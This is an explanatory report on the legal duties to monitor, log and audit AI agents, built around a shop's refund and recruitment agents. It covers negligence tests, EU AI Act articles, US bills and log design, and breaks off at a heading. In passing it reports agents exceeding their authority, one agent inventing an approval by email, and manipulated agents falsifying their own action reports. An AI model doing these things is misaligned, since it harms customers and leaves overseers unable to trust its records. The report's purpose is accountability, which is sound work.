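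Going without logs seldom solves the problem, because constructive knowledge includes what reasonable diligence would have revealed. The Commission refused to accept Blakeley's empty files as proof of good behaviour. A&O Shearman, citing the taskforce's statement, report that English courts can draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to record or keep information made the facts uncertain. The shop would also lose evidence it needs for its defence.

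Repairing known faults raises the same worry. The taskforce thinks a company that builds an AI application may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has issued updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman see a perverse incentive in this, since it seems to penalise the company for trying to prevent harm. But they expect the incentive to issue updates to be stronger, because withholding one could itself be a breach of duty and makes harm more likely.

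The worry remains valid for a shop that monitors more closely than a careful shop would, because it may discover problems that it would otherwise have had no duty to know about, and would then have to deal with them. But it still only has to respond reasonably, which may require little if the problem is small. The most dangerous course is to collect warnings that nobody reads, because the shop then counts as knowing about the problems but gets no benefit from the warnings.

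### The Hand formula

Hand turned the comparison of cost and risk into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), which concerned an unattended barge at a pier in Manhattan. The court had to decide whether a careful owner would have kept an attendant on board. Let B be the burden, or cost, of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. A careful organisation takes the precaution if

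B < P × L

According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a defendant who omits a precaution that meets this condition is liable for negligence. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the right-hand side should be the expected loss the precaution would prevent.

The shop's five breaches cost £2,000 a week. Suppose screening software costs about £800 a week and stops four of them (the section on detection explains where such figures come from). The software saves £1,600 a week, twice what it costs, so a shop that doesn't use it is careless by this test.

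Suppose staff review all 50,000 actions by hand. At four minutes per action and £30 an hour, each review costs £2. The full review would cost £100,000 a week and save at most £2,000, so the shop is not required to do it. The cheaper review assumed earlier, at £150,000 a year, also costs more than it would save, and it pays for only about seven seconds of staff time per action.

Whether the shop must take a precaution depends on which others it already has. Suppose a cap in the payment system costs £50 a week to maintain and stops three of the five breaches. The remaining two cost £800 a week. If screening still catches four-fifths of them, it saves £640, which is less than screening costs, so the shop no longer has to screen. A seller's lawyer should therefore look first for the cheapest precaution the shop has not taken, which for many agents will be a barrier.

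The formula also depends on facts that the shop can get only by monitoring. Without the cap, £800 of screening is worth buying if the agent commits more than two and a half breaches a week at £400 each. A shop that has never checked its agent does not know whether the agent exceeds that rate. It has to do some measurement before it can claim that further monitoring would cost too much.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* anticipates a different argument from developers, that AI agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. Developers who argue this confuse the value of the agent with the burden of the precaution. If the agent saves the shop £100,000 a year, that is a reason not to ban it, but not a reason to omit screening that would preserve nearly all of that benefit. The argument works only against a precaution that would make the agent much slower or less useful, because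 the lost benefit is then part of B.

The formula is an American measure of fault, and *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) warns that legal systems differ in how they measure and even define fault. Blycha and colleagues make a similar comparison without a formula, weighing the burden of an available precaution against the seriousness of harm from an agent that acts at scale without human review. They conclude that a responsible director could not approve such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority.

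### What the formula leaves out

The formula is hard to apply to rare, very large losses because nobody knows how often they will happen. Suppose that the shop's agent can read customers' bank details, and that once in ten years a manipulated conversation leads it to publish them all, at a cost of £1 million. The expected loss is about £1,900 a week, nearly the same as from the wrongful refunds. The shop can measure the refunds, but after ten years without a leak it still could not tell whether to expect one every ten years or every hundred. If the rate is one every hundred years, the expected loss falls to about £190 a week and an £800 precaution is no longer worth taking.

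*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes replacing the negligence test, for losses larger than a company could pay, with rules modelled on those for nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced models would bear strict but limited liability for events that caused, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe, and would have to insure against that liability. Trout expects insurers to monitor the developers and advise them on preventing losses. Insurers would then take over from courts some of the decisions about which precautions are reasonable. They would have their own money at risk but would face the same lack of data.

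*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a European Commission statement from 2000 that the proportionality of precautionary measures "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". It also applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle to AI, so that regulators could act against the worst outcomes before the evidence is conclusive. These arguments concern what governments may require in advance, and they don't directly change what a court would expect of the shop in a negligence claim.

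Violations of rights cause the opposite problem, because the financial loss can be too small to justify a precaution. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses ten refunds a week, worth £20 each, to customers with foreign-sounding names. The total is £200, so an £800 precaution would fail the test. Equality law still prohibits the discrimination, even though preventing it would cost more than the victims lose. Monitoring can also burden rights. Screening every conversation exposes customers' messages to more people and software, and a calculation that counts only staff time and licence fees leaves out that exposure.

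### The Reasonable Agent Standard

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a Reasonable Agent Standard, under which courts would look for particular design features instead of weighing costs case by case. A developer would be taking reasonable care if the agent's design enforced the norms people follow when they plan together. The agent must describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. When someone may rely on its advice, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is. During long tasks, it must check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal. Whoever controls the logging must keep tamper-evident records, and a court could hold missing records against that party.

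Yao gives the example of a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A confirmation step would have prevented this, and a court could check the agent's code, interface and logs to see whether it had one. Yao regards this as the standard's main practical advantage, because judges and juries would not have to decide whether an AI's outputs were reasonable, which most of them lack the expertise to do.

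A feature's presence is easy to verify but is weak evidence of care. Blakeley had a disciplinary policy, and an inspector checking a list of required features would have marked it as present. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to approving whatever a confirmation screen contains, and that nobody has yet tested the standard against court decisions or users' behaviour. The standard also has no counterpart to the fourth element of the workplace defence, so a company could have all four features and keep perfect records without ever acting on them.

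Another reason the standard fits the refund agent less well than the Davos agent is that Yao mostly considers agents that act for their users, who have every reason to refuse an unwanted expense. The refund agent's user is the customer, who will gladly confirm a £350 refund. The shop's staff must therefore give the confirmation, and the agent must keep to the shop's goal. With those changes, the standard is a useful minimum for developers, but it does not specify how much a deployer should check.

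The word "reasonable" does not specify how many of 50,000 actions an engineer should check, and a common objection to all these tests is that it is too vague to guide design. Blakeley's case supports the objection, since the judge and the Commission reached opposite conclusions from the same files. But regulators can make a vague standard more definite. Washington's statute does not define a "thorough" programme or "effective" enforcement, but the state's safety department supplied a 22-page directive with a checklist. Once the shop has measured its breaches, the Hand formula can also produce definite answers, as it did for the £800 screening.

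*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes a more exact solution. Before deploying an AI system, a company would file a record that sets a time limit, a level of monitoring and a fallback for when the system has to stop. The shop might declare that its agent will run for 90 days, that software will screen every refund, and that staff will take over if it finds more than ten breaches in a week. If the agent were still running on day 91 without a new evaluation, or after an eleventh breach in a week, the shop would have violated a filed duty, and a court would not need to decide whether its conduct was reasonable. Airworthiness certificates work similarly, remaining effective only while the operator maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

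This would give engineers a number, but someone would still have to choose it. A company that writes its own limits has an incentive to make them generous, so a regulator would have to judge whether ten breaches a week is acceptable, using something like the Hand formula. A fixed record can also become outdated as better monitors appear, which is how the tug owners ended up without radios. A short time limit reduces that problem but requires more frequent evaluations. The record would replace the inquiry into reasonableness only if a regulation required the record, because the proposal relies on negligence per se, which applies to violations of a statute or regulation.

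## What statutes, regulators and contracts require

No statute in force in December 2026 requires the shop to check a fixed share of its refund agent's actions. The closest measures cover other kinds of agent, start in 2027 or later, or are still bills. For now, the shop mainly has to comply with general consumer, data protection and negligence law, which applies whatever technology it uses.

### Which agents the EU's high-risk rules cover

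The AI Act's main monitoring duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. An agent is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. It is also high-risk if its developer intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that Annex III covers only specified uses within these areas, so an agent can work in one of them without being high-risk.

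The refund agent falls outside both annexes. Suppose the shop opens a branch in Dublin and uses a second agent there to rank job applicants and invite the best to interview, but forbids it to reject anyone without a recruiter's approval. This agent is high-risk because Annex III includes software that filters job applications.

Developers sell many agents for general office work, which makes the intended use hard to establish. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its developer excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone has no effect if the rest of the material indicates that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A developer's written exclusion would then need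 other evidence to support it, much as an employer's written safety rule does.

If the developer has excluded recruitment and the shop uses the agent for it anyway, the shop takes over the developer's duties. Under Article 25, as recently amended, the original developer must then help with technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But the developer owes none of this help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use, so the shop would have to meet those duties without it.

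None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force six days earlier and postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute much of the delay to late technical standards, which are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into detailed requirements.

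Data protection law already applies to both agents if they handle personal data in the EU. If a company's use of such data is likely to put people at high risk, it must assess the impact beforehand and review the assessment when the risk changes. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this works well for agents, because it is hard to specify in advance which data an agent will use and for what purpose.

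### What Article 26 demands of deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the shop will have to do as deployer of the recruitment agent. The shop must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the agent according to the developer's instructions. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the agent's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use".

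If the shop has reason to think the agent may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act). After a serious incident, the shop must immediately notify the developer first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A large company that violates Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

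Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this monitoring duty requires only passive observation, and suspension when a risk arises. Article 14 requires developers to build oversight measures into a high-risk system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, but the researchers argue that Article 26 does not require the deployer to carry them out. On that reading, the shop could decline a developer's instruction to have a recruiter read every proposed rejection. They find this troubling because the deployer is closest to what the agent does.

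The text of Article 26 of the EU AI Act supports treating the provider's human oversight measures as binding on the deployer. Paragraph 1 obliges the deployer to use the system as instructed, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe those measures. Paragraph 3 leaves the deployer free to organise its resources for the purpose of "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which would make little sense if the deployer could decline to implement them. The duty to suspend use arises when the deployer has "reason to consider" that there is a risk. This resembles constructive knowledge, so a deployer that avoided looking at its own records might still be in breach.

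Gardhouse and colleagues' criticism is stronger on what the monitoring must consist of, because Article 26 leaves that to the developer's instructions. They accept in a footnote that the article may contain a real-time auditing obligation, but one that depends on those instructions. Suppose the recruitment agent ranks 2,000 applicants a week, and the instructions require the shop to have a recruiter check a random 5% of them and to stop the agent if more than 2% of those checked have a serious error. The shop must then check 100 applicants and stop the agent at the third serious error. This rule would stop an agent with a true serious error rate of 5% in about 88% of weeks, and one with a rate of 1% in about 8%. If the instructions require only that the shop "monitor performance regularly", it could arguably comply by having a manager glance at a monthly chart.

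The developer may ask little of customers in its instructions, because demanding instructions put them off. Or it may write instructions so demanding that no customer could follow them, then blame the customer for any failure. The market surveillance authority could object to either, but only if it reads the instructions.

Article 26 also leaves a gap when a company adds its own restrictions. The shop, not the developer, banned unapproved rejections. If the agent breaks that rule without departing from the developer's instructions or endangering anyone's rights, Article 26 does not require the shop to notice. The article also has no specific provision on evasion. A bank's duty depends even less on the developer, because a bank meets the monitoring requirement by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

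### What developers must do after release

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to collect, record and analyse data about the system's performance throughout its life, to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the developer must write a plan for it before release.

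Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The developer must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete.

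The EU's reporting rules cover harm to people and to certain public interests, and a breach of an internal restriction matters under them only as a possible cause of that harm. If the recruitment agent rejects 300 applicants without approval, and rejects women far more often than equally qualified men, that probably infringes equality law, so the shop must tell the developer and the developer must report it. If the agent rejects the same number without approval but for sound reasons, neither company has anything to report, even though the agent has broken the shop's rule just as often.

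The delay affects Articles 72 and 73 indirectly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* places the postponed rules in the first three sections of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so the two articles seem to have little to apply to until December 2027.

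The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties under Article 55 since August 2025. They must test their models adversarially, assess and reduce EU-wide risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. It requires every such developer to assess four risks, including loss of control, and calls for tests of the model inside an agent with tools. Gardhouse and colleagues think the code's risk assessment framework is comparatively good, but find that it offers little on controlling agents, for example through emergency stops. So the company behind the refund agent's model may already have to watch for dangerous behaviour, while the shop that gave the agent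 access to its money has no such duty under the Act.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets victims with at least $5,000 in losses sue. Intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. A nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, is testing how far existing law reaches by suing OpenAI under California's equivalent statute.

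On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill to close this gap. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as imposing criminal and civil liability for hacking incidents. The bill is not yet binding. It was still a proposal on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its article, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

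According to the news site MeriTalk, the bill would make an operator, meaning a deployer, liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent was capable of hacking. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue either company to stop its conduct.

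Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and it is not obvious whose recklessness the operator test concerns. In MeriTalk's summary, it is the agent's, but software has no state of mind that a court could examine. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an opinion article in which Hawley instead proposed making users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Hawley's version makes more legal sense, but it could discourage monitoring, because an operator that ignored warnings would look reckless, while one that never switched them on could say it knew of no risk.

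Developers could not plead ignorance, because "reason to know" includes what sensible testing would have revealed. Any agent that can write code and use the internet can probably hack something, and its developer has reason to know that, so in practice the legal test for developers would depend on their safeguards.

The "reason to know" test is severe when applied to criminal law, though, because it could convict a developer that merely should have known, and Murphy spoke of prison for the heads of AI companies. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports on a discussion in Washington where participants warned against automatically attributing criminal intent to a developer because its agent broke the law. They acknowledged that recklessness is enough under some criminal statutes. "Reason to know" is a lower bar than recklessness and closer to ordinary negligence.

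An unapproved £350 refund is not hacking, so the bill would not cover it. The bill might apply if the refund agent found a seller's password in an old email, logged into the seller's bank account and took the money back. Courts may also impose duties on developers without a new statute. Dickinson Wright reports that Florida's attorney general is asking for an order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved.

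Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a different bill with a similar name, concerns agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that companies offering such agents would have to register with the US Federal Trade Commission and keep real-time records for the user. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not address when such an agent can legally bind its user. The bill would not apply to the shop's refund agent, which acts for the shop.

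### Colorado's narrower law

In 2024 Colorado enacted a law that would have required deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against discrimination, run a risk-management programme and review each system every year, but the state replaced it before those duties took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed the replacement, which the Colorado General Assembly summarises in *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new duties start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay them.

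The act covers technology that uses personal data to help decide whether, or on what terms, someone gets education, work, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. It would cover an insurer's claims agent, and the shop's recruitment agent if the shop hired in Colorado, but not decisions about retail refunds.

A written restriction can help a company stay outside the act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes software that converses with consumers if nobody markets, configures or intends it for the decisions listed above and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output for them. The exclusion does not require anyone to check that the software and its users obey the policy. If a lender's chatbot violates the policy by telling applicants that they do not qualify for a loan, the lender could argue that the act still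 does not apply, because it never intended this use and had prohibited it. The Commission's draft guidelines are stricter, because under them an exclusion fails if the developer's own material suggests that the excluded use is feasible.

Developers must give deployers instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and human review, and tell them about updates likely to affect the results. Deployers must notify consumers that they use the technology, keep records, and explain an adverse decision in plain language within 30 days. They must also offer correction of inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review. The sections on deployers contain no duty to monitor, or even to follow the developer's monitoring instructions, so "passive observation" would be a fairer description of this act than of Article 26.

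The human reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the original evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output. But the review happens only when a consumer asks for it after an adverse outcome, so it can reveal an agent that wrongly refuses insurance claims but not one that approves claims without authority.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected. A deployer can therefore neglect its duties at little risk until it receives notice. The act creates no new right for consumers to sue, but it determines how courts divide fault between developer and deployer when someone sues for discrimination under existing law.

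### Guidance from regulators

The CMA's guidance on AI agents is advisory, but the consumer law it explains is binding. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself whether a business has broken consumer law, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover if it has. If the refund agent withholds money that customers are entitled to, the shop can be in breach even if it followed the CMA's advice on regular checks. The checks make a breach less likely and give the shop evidence to show the CMA, but they are not in themselves a defence.

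IMDA's framework is also advisory, and no dedicated statute enforces it. A business in Singapore can ignore its recommendations without breaking any law, though a court could consult them when deciding what a careful deployer would have done.

American stockbrokers face stricter rules. Rule 3110 of FINRA, the self-regulatory body that most of them must join, requires each firm to maintain a system for supervising its staff that is reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. FINRA wrote the rule for people, but in 2024 it reminded firms that its rules are technologically neutral and still apply when they use generative AI. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that firms using AI agents consider how to track an agent's actions, where to require a human decision and how to limit what the agent can do. These suggestions create no new obligations. But a broker whose agent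 recommended unsuitable shares would have to defend its whole supervisory system under Rule 3110, and if it had considered none of the suggestions, it would find that hard to explain.

Other American companies have less specific guidance. Baker McKenzie reports that US cybersecurity and national security agencies have signalled that they expect companies to govern, monitor and explain what their agents do. A presidential order of June 2026 instead directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use agents for crime. The FTC's binding ban on unfair or deceptive practices does not mention agents, but a former FTC official at the discussion Keith covered said it could apply to companies using AI.

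### What each company can see and change

Neither company could do all the monitoring alone, because each has information and controls that the other lacks. For the refund agent, the monitoring is divided roughly as follows.

| | Developer | Deployer (the shop) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Can test and change it | Can only measure how the agent behaves |
| Tools, permissions and payment limits | Decides which settings exist | Chooses the settings for its own agent |
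| Whether a payment was justified | Usually cannot tell | Can compare it with orders and approvals |
| A fault that affects many customers | Can detect it if customers report problems | Sees only its own cases |
| Updates to the model | Decides when they happen and what they change | Can test again, if it hears about the update in time |

An experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates why testing by the developer is not enough. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its own offices, and the business lost money. Anthropic then tried again with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second agent as "CEO", and the results in its offices improved substantially. When the same system ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and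 ordered live fish. These are only anecdotes, but customers at the newspaper exposed weaknesses that Anthropic's own staff had not.

The statutes broadly follow this division. The EU and Colorado both require the developer to describe the system and its limitations, and hold the deployer responsible for how it uses the system. The weak point is the information that has to pass between them, which must pass twice when the model company, agent company and shop are separate. The AI Act requires model developers to give the companies that build on their models a "good understanding" of capabilities and limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues object that a developer can meet this requirement with a list of strengths and a few general caveats, and that the Act gives the recipient few ways to demand more.

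They are also concerned that the Act asks so little of deployers, who perhaps have the most control over an agent in use. That concern is persuasive for the settings in the second row of the table and the payments in the third. The shop can lower a limit in minutes, and only the shop knows whether a parcel came back. But requiring a shop with 12 staff to evaluate the model itself would be pointless. A sensible rule would require each company to do the checks that only it can do and to pass on what it finds.

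### Contracts that shift the loss

Contracts often allocate responsibility differently from the table. Dickinson Wright quotes the updated commercial terms of one large AI provider, which make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Such terms can exclude the provider's liability to the business and can also include an indemnity, a promise by the business to reimburse the provider for claims by others.

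Suppose a faulty update causes the refund agent to take £60,000 from the earnings of a seller who has never dealt with the developer. In English and American law, a contract generally cannot impose burdens on someone who did not agree to it, so the developer's terms do not remove any claim the seller has against the developer or the shop. If an English court holds both companies liable for the same loss, the seller can normally recover the full £60,000 from either. The terms affect only how the companies then divide the loss between themselves. If the developer pays and has an indemnity from the shop, it can demand the £60,000 from the shop, but if the shop has gone bankrupt, the developer bears the loss despite the indemnity.

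The seller might still lose against the developer because English courts seldom allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss like this. The claim against the shop is more promising because the two have an agreement, but the shop can try to use that agreement to limit its liability. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can exclude liability for financial loss caused by its negligence only if the term is reasonable.

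A contract cannot transfer a regulatory duty. A shop may pay the developer of its recruitment agent to monitor it, but Article 26 of the EU AI Act leaves the duty with the shop as deployer. If the developer failed to monitor the agent, the regulator could fine the shop, which would then have to claim the money back under the contract.

Clauses that put every loss on the customer can also weaken the developer's incentive to monitor. Suppose that a fault in the model costs each of 100 shops £1,000 a year, and that the developer could find and fix it for £20,000. The repair would save the shops £100,000 a year in total. But no single shop would pay £20,000 to save £1,000 a year, and most would not know that the others had the same problem. If the terms leave all the losses with the shops, the developer gains only goodwill from the repair. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but small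 ones usually have to accept what they are offered. The Senate Judiciary Committee's proposed *AI LEAD Act* might help. It includes a title on "unconscionable liability limitations" alongside sections on the liability of developers and deployers.

A contract is more useful for obtaining information and control. The shop could ask for notice before each model update, a chance to test it, reports of similar faults at other customers and access to the developer's logs. Article 25 of the AI Act will require the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, but the deployer has no equivalent right and depends on the instructions and on what it can negotiate. For a small shop, access to the logs may be worth more than an indemnity, because without them it may be unable to show whether the £60,000 went missing because of the developer's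 update or its own settings.

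## Keeping and auditing records of agent actions

A log automatically records what an agent does, and under whose authority, at the time it acts. An audit later examines logs and outcomes to see whether the agent obeyed its restrictions. EU law will require logs only for high-risk agents, and only from December 2027. The shop needs logs for its refund agent anyway, as evidence if someone brings a claim.

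### What a log entry must contain

A bank statement alone cannot show whether staff approved a £350 refund. An entry like this one, for Tuesday, 1 December 2026, can.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:32:07 UTC |
| Agent | Refund agent 2 |
| Person responsible | Head of customer service |
| Model and instructions | Model release 4.1, instructions version 17 |
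| Permission in force | Refunds up to £200, or more with staff approval |
| Action requested | Refund £350 to the card used for order 88120 |
| Reason given | Customer returned a faulty chair |
| Approval | £350 for order 88120, by employee 27 at 14:31:40 |
| Result | Allowed and paid, bank reference 60417 |
| Hand-off | Request came from the enquiry agent, task 7730 |

Because rules change, the auditor needs to know which permission was in force when the agent acted. If the shop raised its refund limit to £500 on Wednesday, a refund made on Tuesday must still be checked against the earlier limit. The version numbers let the auditor see whether breaches began when the developer replaced the model or when the shop rewrote the agent's instructions. The person responsible for the agent is whoever can change it or shut it down. An August 2026 opinion article in Observer recommends naming a responsible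 person for every deployed system.

The approval has to state the amount and the order, since "approved" alone could refer to £35. It should also come from the system where staff record approvals. In Lee and colleagues' workplace tests, one agent invented an approval by email.

Records need separate fields for the requested action and its result, because a payment can fail, or time out and go through twice when the agent retries. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a system that records allowed, blocked, pending and approved actions as distinct states. Blocked attempts are worth keeping. If the payment system stops 30 unapproved refunds in a week, no breach has occurred, but the agent is plainly not following its instructions and only the payment system's block is protecting the shop.

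Records should show when one agent passes work to another. For example, an enquiry agent that talks to customers may have no power to pay refunds and have to ask a refund agent. In the sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each task has its own identifier and that of the task that called it, so an auditor can trace a request to its origin. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the whole chain of delegation as it stood at the time, not just the last credential in it. With only the last credential, an auditor could see that the refund agent was allowed to pay, but not that the request came from the enquiry agent, which had no such permission.

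Even a log like this may not record enough for a high-risk agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from how people and AI systems divide the work, which records of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not capture. For the shop's recruitment agent, a log showing that a recruiter approved 40 rejections would give a very different impression if it also showed that the recruiter had opened none of the applications.

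### Why the agent should not write its own log

The payment system should write the refund entry as the request passes through it. The agent can add its own report, but that report is text from the same model whose actions are being checked. A model asked to explain an answer produces a plausible account afterwards, and Observer's article cites research showing that such accounts can misrepresent what drove the answer. The agent may also lack information about what happened at the bank.

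Whatever makes an agent break a rule can also corrupt its report of what it did. A customer's message that tricks the agent into paying £350 could also trick it into recording £150. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also record reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out what to do, including plans it rejected. A trace that lists splitting a refund as an option would give an auditor good reason to check that order, but it would not prove what the agent paid.

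*Right to History* (2026) reviewed several tools for building agents and found that, as of February 2026, none produced a lasting record that outsiders could verify and that would reveal tampering. LangGraph, for example, could pause an agent until a person decided, but left no verifiable history of the pause. A business that buys an agent with "human approval" should therefore find out whether the agent keeps any record of the approval. *Auditable Agents* reports that checking and recording each action before it runs added less than ten milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to leave out such records.

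An independent log can still contain false statements. If the agent reports that a customer returned a chair, the payment system will store that statement whether or not it is true. The auditor has to compare the statement with the warehouse's record of parcels received.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the developer's monitoring after release, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match,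 and who verified the result.

For other systems, engineers have to work out which fields to log from the purposes of the log. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* page suggests logging every run of the model, which serves all three purposes, and keeping records for tracing a fault back to the training data.

Article 19, reprinted on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page, requires the developer to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6), in the European Commission's edition, places the same duty on the deployer. Banks and other financial institutions covered by EU governance rules keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

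Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. Whichever company runs the recruitment agent on its own computers, the developer or the shop, will hold most of the logs and must keep them. A separate company that only supplied the underlying model is normally neither developer nor deployer of the recruitment system, so neither article seems to require it to keep any logs.

Six months is a minimum and may well be too short. In Ireland, a rejected applicant normally has six months to bring a discrimination claim, but this can be extended to twelve. A shop that deletes its logs as soon as the Act allows could lose its evidence before a claim arrives. The Act sets no minimum period for the refund agent's logs, but a customer in England usually has six years to sue for breach of contract.

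A company can have a retention policy and still be unable to find its logs. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, which draws on assessments of about a dozen organisations, reports that most medium-sized companies had such a policy but often could not show that it covered the AI systems in question or that somebody knew how to retrieve the records. This is one consultant's experience rather than a survey, but the shop can easily check for the same problem by picking a refund from five months ago and asking for its log entry.

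These duties will not cover some agents even after December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market by then falls within the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Developers often replace the models inside their agents, so there will probably be disputes about whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

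### Unfinished technical standards

Companies usually prefer to follow a harmonised European standard, because the law then presumes that they meet the corresponding requirement. As of early December 2026, no such standard exists for logging. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard under the Act appeared in October 2026, but it covers quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms.

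The international ISO/IEC 24970 and CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, which adapts the international work to the AI Act, are draft standards for logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft, while the European one had only gone out to national bodies for comment. The European draft's listing gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties start. Another delay would not postpone the duties, because legislators set fixed dates that are not tied to the standards (Legal 500).

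The European draft has stricter requirements than the Act for some retention periods. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the developer must ensure that logs are kept long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. The draft also treats the absence of an expected change as an event, which would include an approval that staff never gave.

But the draft defines traceability more narrowly than the shop needs. A log must only let an authority or the developer verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The shop's own ban on rejecting applicants without a recruiter's approval is not part of that purpose unless the developer included it. A log could therefore meet the standard without recording the approvals, so the shop should specify those fields itself.

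The 2025 draft international standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, describes log entries made up of components such as time, source, event type, content and severity. It also requires developers to document what the system does when logging fails, for example because storage is full. For the refund agent, the safest response is to stop issuing refunds until logging works again.

### How a hash chain reveals alterations

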